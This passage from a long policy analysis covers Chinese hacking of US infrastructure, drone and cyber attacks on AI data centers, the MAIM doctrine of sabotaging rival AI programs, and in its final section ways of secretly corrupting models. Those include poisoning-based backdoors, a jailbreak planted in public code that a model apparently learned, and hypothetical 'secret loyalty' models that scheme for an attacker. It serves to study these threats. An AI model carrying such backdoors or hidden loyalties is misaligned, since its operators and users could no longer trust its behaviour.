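- **Costs.** It should direct its own hacking at Chinese campaigns and the networks behind them, carry out more takedowns, and prepare sanctions and export controls.
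- **Resilience.** Software companies should be liable for selling insecure products, and critical industries should have to meet minimum security standards.
- **Capacity.** The government should rebuild the agencies that would have to do all this.

*The Cyber Gap* makes a stronger case for better defenses than for punishing China for its hacking. Ferren himself had argued, in an article that Homeland Security Newswire reprinted as *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, that American hacking "cannot stop or even substantially diminish Beijing's campaigns." He objected to a strategy that relied on offense while the government cut CISA's budget and staff. *The Cyber Gap* gives offense the more modest purpose of buying time for reforms at home.

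Taking down a botnet may delay its operators only briefly. When the FBI destroyed the KV botnet, Volt Typhoon was already replacing it with a network that was harder to find, though building the replacement took effort that the group could have used against new victims. Sanctions might do more, but Segal concedes that some of the recommendations risk Chinese retaliation. That risk would be greater in a crisis over Taiwan, so penalties meant to discourage prepositioning are easier to impose before one begins.

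The report's proposals are meant to stop a single break-in from spreading to thousands of other organizations. The report doesn't claim that they would keep China out. Although the proposals are mainly about infrastructure, limiting the spread of break-ins would also help frontier labs, because they depend on many of the same suppliers.

### From utilities to AI labs

No public account of Volt Typhoon names a frontier lab or an AI data center as a victim, but there is some evidence of Chinese interest in both. OpenAI said in October 2024 that a suspected Chinese group had sent malicious emails to its employees and that its security systems had blocked them. In June 2025, Nextgov reported that American agencies thought Salt Typhoon had probably compromised Digital Realty, which rents data center space to many companies. Neither case shows hidden access to a lab's own systems, and Salt Typhoon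 usually conducts espionage rather than sabotage.

The locations of Volt Typhoon's victims don't show an interest in AI either. California has the headquarters of several labs, and Texas has some of the largest new AI data centers, but Hawaii has neither, and the military explanation fits all three states. The targeting of Energy Department facilities is more suggestive, because the department's national laboratories run some of the country's most powerful supercomputers, but the public accounts don't identify the facilities.

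The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that labs are free of such access. Lumen tells victims privately and doesn't publish their names, and a lab has reasons to keep quiet about a break-in. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for at least five years before anyone found it, and nearly all of the labs' largest data centers are newer than that, so an intruder in one of them might not have been found yet. But labs have more money and security staff than a town's water department, so the intrusion at Littleton doesn't show that the hackers are inside a lab.

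Access to a lab's suppliers would still be useful to an attacker. An electric utility's records could show which substations and lines serve a data center, and control of the utility's equipment might allow the attacker to cut the supply. An attack on a water utility could affect data centers that use water for cooling. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) reports that attacks on water utilities in at least 12 American states in July 2026, which it links to Iran, caused some operators to lose control of their systems and led to a loss of pressure. The American agencies also warned in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon could interfere with the heating and cooling of server rooms, which would threaten any data center whose building controls it could reach.

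Access to a telecommunications company would let a state disconnect a data center from its customers. A training run inside a single building could continue for a while, but a military that used the lab's models over that connection would be cut off from them. Telecom access is less useful for theft, because labs can encrypt the traffic between their sites so that a listener learns only who is communicating and how much. Employees' ordinary phone calls are easier to exploit. Salt Typhoon listened in on calls, and the experts at RAND's workshop worried that a valuable idea could leak that way.

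IT suppliers offer the most direct route into a lab. A company that manages a customer's computers can usually change their settings or install software on them, and an intruder who takes over its management system may be able to do the same, for espionage or sabotage. How far the intruder gets depends on what the lab lets the supplier access. Someone who breaks into a firm that manages office laptops might reach research documents but not the model weights, if those are on a separate network that the supplier can't reach.

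All of these routes have the weakness shown in the first column of the table. China could disrupt American society through whichever utilities its hackers could still access when the crisis came, but to stop a particular training run, it would still need access to one of the few companies that serve that site. A large data center that opened last year may get its power through new equipment that an old foothold doesn't reach. China could improve its chances by gaining several footholds around each important site, but that campaign would have to focus much more on AI than anything now public about Volt Typhoon.

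The United States would face the same problem if it wanted to stop a Chinese developer's training run. It has long placed implants abroad, so it plausibly has access to some Chinese infrastructure, but no public evidence shows that this access extends to the utilities or suppliers of any particular Chinese AI data center.

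## Attacks on data centers and their power supply

Chinese hackers have had access to American utilities for years, and a data center can't run without electricity. Under the fourth premise, disabling a rival's AI is worth more in a crisis, but it helps a state only if the machines stay off long enough to matter. The debate about attacks on data centers was mostly hypothetical until 2026. Since then, Iran has struck commercial data centers in the Gulf with drones, and Ukraine has struck data centers in Russia that held AI chips.

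### What a large AI site depends on

Electricity reaches a large site over high-voltage lines, and transformers lower the voltage for the machines. If the supply fails, batteries run the equipment for the few minutes backup generators need to start. Almost all the electricity becomes heat, so the cooling has to run constantly. If it stops, operators must shut the chips down within minutes. Fiber-optic cables carry data in and out. Mint's *Decoded* points out that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a site even if its servers are intact.

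Some companies build data centers without full backup power. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it had left out on-site generators and backup batteries for the AI chips at its new Atlanta site because the grid there was reliable enough. That saving is sensible if the main dangers are storms and ordinary faults, but the grid's past reliability does not show whether it would withstand an attack by a hostile state.

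The world has more than 10,000 data centers, according to New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but very few could train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the computing hardware at each of the largest sites can draw. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, ranked first in September at about 946 megawatts. By November, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had passed it at about 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third at about 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch thinks its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

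These figures exclude cooling and other losses. Epoch usually adds about 20 percent for them at a company like Amazon, which brings New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 megawatts at its peak. Few backup systems are built to supply that much power for long.

Large transformers are among the slowest parts to replace, because manufacturers build many of them to order. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. On-site power plants are also slow to replace. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) found that gas turbines were already sold out, and estimated that a gas plant of several hundred megawatts would take five to seven years to set up, or a little over two if the government removed permitting and supply obstacles. By contrast, a crew can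 usually repair a cut fiber cable on land within days.

Utilities can restore power before a newly ordered transformer arrives. They keep spares, have arrangements to share them, and can often repair a damaged unit. In April 2013, unknown attackers damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted power to avoid a large blackout and had the substation working again after 27 days.

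Chips could be the hardest part to replace in a crisis over Taiwan. Most AI accelerators are made there, and in April 2025 almost all of the capacity for packaging them (joining the processor to its memory) was there too, according to Harris and Harris. During a blockade, a lab could still look for replacement power equipment from suppliers elsewhere, but it might have to take replacement chips from another data center.

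### Hours or months

A training run survives a short outage because the lab regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model. Interruptions are routine. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

Suppose that a lab is halfway through a 90-day run that uses all of New Carlisle. It saves a copy every hour and needs 12 hours to restart the machines after a shutdown. (These are invented figures, but the lengths of the outages below come from real cases or published estimates.)

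| The site is down for | Source of the figure | Delay if the lab waits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Longest blackout in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid | Up to 19 hours |
| 27 days | Repairs to the California substation | About 4 weeks |
| 6 months | Gladstone's lower estimate for a damaged data center | About 6 months |
| 128 weeks | Average wait for a new power transformer | About 2.5 years |

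The lab could instead move the training run to another data center. If it could use half of Colossus 2, or 473 megawatts, and each megawatt did as much work there as at the original site, the remaining 45 days of training would take about 99 days. Moving would take a week, so the total delay would be about 61 days. The lab would therefore wait for a 27-day repair but move the run if repairs would take more than about 61 days.

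A delay of that length could outlast a blockade. If the blockade lasted 60 days and the attack came on the first day, a lab that would have finished its model on day 45 would instead finish it on day 106. The lab would still have its latest saved copy, which might be good enough for most military purposes. The attack would matter most if the second half of the training would have added something that the armed forces badly needed.

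An attack on data centers could also interrupt access to a finished model in daily use. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that data centers have become more valuable targets as federal agencies come to rely on AI for daily decisions and emergency management. If a military command used a model to plan its operations, losing it for six hours at a critical moment could do more harm than delaying a training run by a month. But companies serve a popular model from many data centers, so an attacker would probably have to disable several sites or the user's connection to them.

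### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Iran was retaliating against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases after the United States and Israel attacked it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires (Fortune, 2026).

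Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centers that are meant to back each other up. The UAE region has three. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes took out two of them at the same time, so the standard recovery plans failed. Some banks had trouble operating. 404 Media reported that Amazon told customers to use remote backups to restore their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

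Amazon warned within days of the drone strikes that recovery would be prolonged, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April, disruption at a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline. At the end of the month, Amazon expected the UAE repairs to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

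On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work before that region went down. Amazon said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

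Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reports that nobody could independently verify this. The Guards gave a different reason for the claimed attack, calling it a response to American airstrikes on the Darkhovin nuclear plant, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so even a successful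 strike would have done little further harm to its customers. The claimed attack looks more like punishment of an American company than an attempt to disable a military service.

The threats have continued. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in late March Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology giants and the Emirati AI company G42. In October, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone in the region who gives money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran considers complicit in attacks on it.

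Investors have mostly stayed in the Gulf, and work on more than $100 billion of AI projects there has generally continued, although insurance costs have risen sharply. But the UAE is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country and putting some facilities underground.

These strikes are the best evidence that damage to data centers can outlast a crisis. They also suggest that a state can consider data centers worth attacking, because Iran used some of its drones and missiles on a cloud company when it had many military targets. But Iran is not a great power, and it was already under attack, so it had little left to lose by provoking the United States. Its targets were at most a few hundred kilometers away. Continued fighting must have slowed the repairs, which would probably go faster at a data center in Indiana. Nobody has reported that the strikes hit a frontier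 training cluster.

A lab that keeps all the saved copies of a model in one region could lose the model along with the building, as some of Amazon's customers lost their data. Storing a copy elsewhere is an easy precaution, but it gives thieves another place to steal the weights from.

The strikes on Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, came closer to AI development. According to Mint, Ukrainian drones hit three of its data centers in October 2026 in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. The sites also held three supercomputers built with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace because of export restrictions. Ukraine then hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

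In this case the victim was a major power, and some of the equipment was made for AI. But the A100 chip dates from 2020, and Yandex is not a frontier lab. There is also no public sign that Ukraine chose the sites for their supercomputers rather than for the everyday services that Russians use. The long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain.

### Hacking the power grid

A state that can't reach a data center with drones might try to cut off its electricity by hacking. Russian hackers have made more publicly known attempts at this than anyone else.

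| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian power distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's demand went unmet for just over an hour |
| April 2022 | High-voltage substations in Ukraine | Defenders stopped an attack that officials said could have affected two million people |
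| October 2022 | A Ukrainian substation | A blackout of undisclosed length during a wave of missile strikes |
| December 2025 | More than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, and a heating plant | No loss of power |

Ukraine's outages were short because the hackers mostly switched equipment off without breaking it. In 2015, Ukrainian crews drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand. Russia's GRU caused another blackout by hacking in October 2022, after months of war, according to a 2023 report by the security firm Mandiant. Missiles did far more lasting damage to the grid because they destroyed transformers.

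On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked wind and solar farms and a heating plant in Poland. They damaged some of the devices that grid operators use to monitor and control the farms remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, which serves almost half a million people, software blocked an attempt to erase data. Investigators disagree about which Russian service was responsible. Poland's national computer emergency team linked the hackers to a group associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ESET and Dragos, two security companies, blamed hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with moderate confidence. The disagreement matters less to utilities, which have to keep out both services, than it does for deterrence, because a government that can't say which service attacked it will find it harder to threaten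 the right people.

Hackers can also destroy machinery. American government researchers showed in 2007 that they could wreck a large generator with remote commands alone, and some of the Polish devices were beyond repair. But no known cyberattack on a grid has disabled a city's main transformers for months. Judging by past attacks, hacking a utility would usually set a training run back by less than a day, although repeated attacks could add up to a longer delay.

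Data centers can also drop off the grid without an attack. On July 10, 2024, a faulty part on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief disturbances in 82 seconds. Data centers in the area switched to backup power to protect their equipment, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once. This left a surplus of power, and the voltage rose until grid operators corrected it. Some data centers stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them by hand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) described the incident in January 2025.

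The incident is partly good news for the labs because the backup systems worked, but it also shows that separate sites can react to one fault in the same way at once. The grid coped with losing 1,500 megawatts of demand, but a single campus may soon use that much. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch tracks, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A sudden shutdown there could disrupt power for other users of the grid, which gives an attacker who wants wide disruption another reason to target AI sites.

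### Twenty thousand dollars

The best-known claim about sabotaging AI data centers comes from Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and security. In November 2024, Harris and Harris visited a data center that housed AI clusters for a large technology company, along with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One of the operators said an attacker could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The facility's security lead thought getting back online would take "A year? Six months at least."

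This is thin evidence for such a large claim. Harris and Harris don't name either man or the site, and they removed the method from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether it would work. The operator was talking about destroying one component, and he assumed the attacker already had the necessary parts. His price was presumably for the equipment, since training a team and getting it out of the country would cost far more. Nobody tried the attack. Another operator said that simple, cheap additions to the building could block the least expensive versions of the attack.

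There are still reasons to take the claim seriously. The security lead knew his own facility and had little reason to exaggerate its weakness. Amazon's experience in the Gulf makes his estimate of six months or more quite believable, though it isn't evidence about the price. In another second-hand account, Time reports that the Harrises had learned of an attack on an unnamed component of a similar data center, which would have disabled the whole facility for months if it had succeeded.

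It is unclear how well the claim applies to the largest sites. Gladstone described a facility worth about $2 billion. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2 to cost about $58 billion when it reaches 1,531 megawatts, so at the same cost per megawatt its present capacity would be worth around $36 billion. A site that size has many transformers and cooling units, so losing one might disable only a small part of it. But it may also have a few parts that everything else depends on, such as its grid connection.

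The price of an attack matters less to a great power than it might seem. In the earlier crisis example, fear of starting a war meant weighing a benefit of 6 against a downside of 7, and the operation itself accounted for only 1 of that 7. A free attack would only break even. A low price mainly increases the number of groups that could attempt an attack, including some that fear retaliation much less than China does.

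### Foreign equipment

A manufacturer could make sabotage easier by building hidden access into its equipment, and a government could stop its companies from exporting spare parts. President Trump tried to address both dangers on August 26, 2026, with Executive Order 14420, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026). The order cites AI and data centers among the reasons a successful attack on the grid would do more harm now than in his first term.

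The executive order covers equipment for the high-voltage grid, including transformers, circuit breakers, industrial control systems and backup generators, but not equipment for local distribution. *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a ban on new purchases from suppliers with ties to any of 24 countries, of which China is by far the most important. The order is narrower than a general ban, because the Secretary of Energy must first determine that a transaction involves such a supplier and poses an undue or unacceptable risk. *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026) therefore describes it as authority to prohibit transactions. The implementing rules are due by December 24.

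The Secretary may order utilities to monitor, isolate or replace equipment already in use, but must consider whether secure replacements are available. They often won't be, because the wait for some transformers is more than two years. Turning away Chinese suppliers could also make those waits longer for a while. The US would then be less vulnerable to hidden access and to a trade cutoff in a later crisis, but more vulnerable to physical damage in the next year or two.

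The order says only that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors". Harris and Harris state that such backdoors are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers, linking to a Christian Broadcasting Network story. The US government has not published proof. The danger of a trade cutoff does not depend on backdoors and is more plausible, since China has restricted exports of other important goods during disputes.

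### Redundancy, distance and the risk of a wider war

The labs' best protection is that they have several sites and are building more. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, today's largest site would have half the capacity of the largest one in seven months, and losing it would be a temporary setback for the American industry. This growth would offer much less protection in a blockade, when nobody can wait seven months and the supply of chips from Taiwan may have stopped.

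Redundancy also protects better against accidents than against attacks. If three zones each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two in the same month is about 0.03 percent, or once in 280 years. But an enemy with enough drones can hit two on the same night, as Iran did. To guard against that, a company needs spare capacity and sites far enough apart that one attack can't reach them all.

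Companies can reduce their dependence on the grid by generating their own electricity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposed AI campuses would have their own off-grid power systems, while others would combine grid power with some on-site generation. A hacker inside the local utility couldn't turn off a campus that isn't connected to it. But an on-site gas plant usually depends on a pipeline, and it puts turbines that are hard to replace right next to the computers. Many of these campuses are still only plans.

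Distance protects American sites from cheap drones launched in China, and a long-range missile aimed at the American mainland could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Agents inside the United States could still do a lot of damage. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones it had smuggled into Russia to hit air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. That operation reportedly took about 18 months to prepare, so China would have to start planning a similar one long before a crisis.

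Some of these obstacles would be smaller for an American attack on Chinese sites, and others would be larger. The American military has bases and long-range aircraft much closer to China than any Chinese forces are to Indiana. But China makes many of the world's transformers and generators, and could probably replace its own more quickly than the United States could. Chips would be harder for China to replace, as they are for Russia. The targets are also smaller, so destroying one would remove much less computing capacity. Epoch estimates that Huawei's large AI data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

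Fear of a wider war probably protects the American sites most during a crisis. The players in Schneider's wargames didn't retaliate for large cyberattacks, but burning a data center in Indiana would be a physical attack on American soil and might well kill people. The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review did not rule out a nuclear response to a major non-nuclear attack on American infrastructure. If China hoped to take Taiwan without a general war, delaying one company's model by two months would rarely be worth the risk of starting one. China might still take that risk if it believed the model was about to decide the war, or if it could make the damage look like an accident.

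## Sabotage meant to stop a rival's AI program

A state could attack a data center because enemy forces are using it. It could also attack because of what it expects a rival's AI program to produce in two or three years, even if the program plays no part in the current fighting. Stopping a program is a much larger task than keeping one site offline until a blockade ends. Governments have tried to stop rivals' programs before, mostly nuclear ones.

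### Delay now or inferiority later

A state that expects a rival to become much stronger has a reason to act while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points to American officials who considered crippling China's nuclear program in the 1960s. The Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about the idea. But even a strong motive may not lead a government to act. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

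*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when AI might tempt a state into such an attack. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the odds are highest if leaders believe that human-level AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

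Delaying a rival is useful mainly if the saboteur uses the time. Suppose a rival is 12 months from a decisive system and the saboteur is 18 months from its own. A six-month delay would let the saboteur catch up, but a two-month delay would not be enough unless the saboteur could repeat it.

A crisis can make waiting look more dangerous, because a rival that gained a decisive advantage during a confrontation could use it immediately. In peacetime a government can watch for a year to see whether alarming forecasts come true. But a program that needs two more years can't determine the outcome of a two-month blockade, so a crisis strengthens the motive for preventive sabotage mostly when a breakthrough seems close or when leaders expect a long conflict.

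### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state with sole control of such a system could dominate every other state, perhaps by making nuclear deterrence useless, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. The paper therefore expects rival governments to watch each other's progress and to sabotage a threatening project rather than wait for it to succeed. They will be able to do this because frontier AI needs huge data centers that are hard to hide. A government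 that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

A state would escalate in steps, first spying on the project and then secretly degrading its training runs. If that failed, it would move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers. The most severe step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this process more predictable. They recommend that governments tell each other which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They also want governments to prepare the means of sabotage, and to build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In their view, governments should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation, and should eventually accept inspections.

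Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on stopping a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison answers some objections, since a saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike or even identify itself, but it also means that MAIM fails if the sabotage doesn't work.

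Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that they can't tell whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter defending the MAIM paper below their essay concedes that this could have been clearer and argues that it is both. The distinction matters because states might sabotage each other's AI even if no government took the paper's advice or agreed to an escalation ladder.

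### Seeing a breakthrough coming

A state must recognize a dangerous AI project in time to stop it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold argues that spies would tend to watch chips and data centers because those are easy to count. Better algorithms could matter as much and would be much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the company wasn't hiding. Arnold also expects progress to come in sudden bursts at many separate labs, which would be hard for any intelligence service to monitor.

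A state watching a rival's AI program can miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance this year, and that an intelligence service detects 90 percent of real bids but mistakes ordinary activity for a bid 10 percent of the time. Only about 32 percent of its warnings would be correct.

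Whether leaders should act on such a warning depends on what they think is at stake. The earlier decision rule needs one change, because sabotage gains nothing if the warning is false. Let *w* be the chance that the warning is right, and let *V* be the loss from falling decisively behind. The state attacks when

w·p·V > c + q·E

With *w* at 0.32, a 30 percent chance of success (*p*) and total costs of 20 on the right, a loss of 100 doesn't justify an attack, because the left side is only 9.6. A loss of 300 raises the left side to 28.8, so the state attacks even though the warning is probably false. That is why it is dangerous to convince leaders that superintelligence means total victory or total defeat. If they also think sabotage has only a 10 percent chance of working, the left side falls back to 9.6 and they wait.

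A crisis would probably make warnings less reliable. Labs would tighten secrecy, stop publishing and perhaps take on urgent military work, all of which could look from abroad like a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. The first point is fair, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier AI development, objects to the second. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a line, but without inspections it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it.

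### Where to draw the line

The proposed line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere. Other analysts think it could take days or weeks.

A lab can also approach the line gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem", because each step is too small to justify an attack. For example, a lab might give AI systems a fifth of its research this year and half the next, without a sudden change on any single day. MIRI adds that a model built for ordinary programming will usually also be better at AI research, and that developers keep improving models after training. The lab itself can't predict how good a model will become at AI research, and a foreign government would have to judge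 this from outside.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But there may be other reasons for that, including how hard the grid is to take down. Vague threats also work better when both sides will agree on what happened, as they would after a national blackout but might not after a lab automates another tenth of its research.

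MIRI would put the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers. Satellites and inspectors could check this more easily. But far more data centers would then cross the line, including many that run ordinary commercial services, and governments would have to give up benefits they already count on. The United States and China are too far along in building such sites for either to accept that line during a crisis.

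### How much delay sabotage has bought

The best-known precedents come from nuclear programs. During the Second World War, German physicists wanted heavy water from a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway for an experimental reactor. Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the plant's heavy-water equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it working again within months. American bombers attacked the plant in November, and the Germans decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegians.

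Ending the heavy water supply took all three attacks, and Germany never got a reactor running. Kurt Diebner, one of the project's leading physicists, later blamed this mainly on the loss of heavy water. But German authorities had already decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb program, so the sabotage probably didn't delay a German bomb. The Allies didn't know about that decision and acted on a reasonable fear about a project they had no clear information about. MAIM's critics expect the same situation with AI.

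Stuxnet, a malicious program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. MIRI estimates that this was only 11 percent of the centrifuges Stuxnet could have affected. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear program at 18 months to two years, though some experts doubted this. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers could fix.

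In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program for nine days before the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the program had been delayed by a few months. In July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. The attack also made the program harder to monitor, because Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 the United States and Israel had attacked Iran again.

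Estimates of the delay in the two Iranian cases range from a few months to about two years, and the attackers had reason to favor the high figures. Both attacks took years to prepare and targeted a few known sites in a country much weaker than China or the United States.

An AI program would be easier to restart than a nuclear program in some respects. A lab can copy an unfinished model to another site overnight, which Germany couldn't do with its heavy water. The lab's researchers would also keep what they had learned. Chips are more like centrifuges, since a state that loses many of them has to make or buy replacements. In the quantitative model of attacks on computing power mentioned earlier, extensive destruction causes a delay of a handful of years, but that is far more destruction than anyone could pass off as an accident.

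A one-year delay could still matter a great deal in AI. If the leader is only six months ahead, losing a year would put it behind. Iran's attackers were not competing with Iran to build a first bomb, so delaying its program only postponed the problem. If the Chinese government stopped American labs for a year, China could overtake them in that time, provided that the Americans did not do the same to China.

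Great powers in a crisis would probably sabotage each other's AI programs. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams commonly did so in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. In the games MIRI's account had to draw on, even physical strikes had not halted AI development. The results depend on what the games' designers assume about sabotage, so they are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the record of sabotage against nuclear programs.

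Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. Early sabotage would show how seriously a state takes the issue, and a rival that pressed on would have to spend money on protection instead of research. They may be right, but this gives up much of the original theory, in which no power would dare to bid for dominance. A government that expects to gain permanent security would hardly abandon its bid because of delays and higher costs.

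### Corrupting a model in secret

Secretly degrading a rival's model is tempting because the victim might never blame anyone. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes "model sabotage", which makes a model less capable, from "model subversion", which makes it serve the attacker. The table sorts the main possibilities by the amount of evidence for each.

| Corruption | Evidence so far | Chance that the lab notices |
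|---|---|---|
| A less capable model | Technically possible; no confirmed state case | High, since labs constantly measure performance |
| A political bias | Technically possible | High, through repeated questions on sensitive topics |
| A backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that a trigger switches on | Shown in experiments | Low, unless testers find the trigger or look inside the model |
| A secret loyalty, meaning a model that schemes for the attacker without a trigger | Conjecture | Unknown, probably lowest |

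A state that only wanted delay would prefer to make the model worse, but that is the sabotage a lab is best placed to detect. If performance suddenly drops, engineers can restore the last good copy. A hidden fault that only slowed training might last longer. If it cut training speed by 10 percent, a 90-day run would take 100 days, and the lab might blame its own software. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their study but consider them quite plausible in an intense arms race. Ten extra days would achieve little for a preventive campaign, unless the fault went unnoticed in every run for years.

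Backdoors have much better experimental support. Attackers usually plant them by poisoning a model's training data with harmful examples. Anthropic researchers and their colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the number needed hardly changed with the model's size. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when the prompt contained a certain phrase, and even the largest model had less than half a percent as many parameters as Kimi K3. Nobody has shown publicly that a few hundred documents could make a frontier model fail in a militarily useful way.

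In one well-known case outside a laboratory, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and in 2025 DeepSeek's R1 apparently learned from it. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. He did this alone, without breaking into anything, but it is still far from a backdoor that makes a drone ignore Chinese ships, the sort of attack Banerjee and Aarne worry about.

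An outsider who poisons public data can't control whether the lab uses it, or whether later training removes its effect. Someone with access to the lab's private data is more likely to succeed, so an agent inside the lab could be as useful for corrupting training data as for theft. In Phantom Transfer, an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI judge given the exact details of how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

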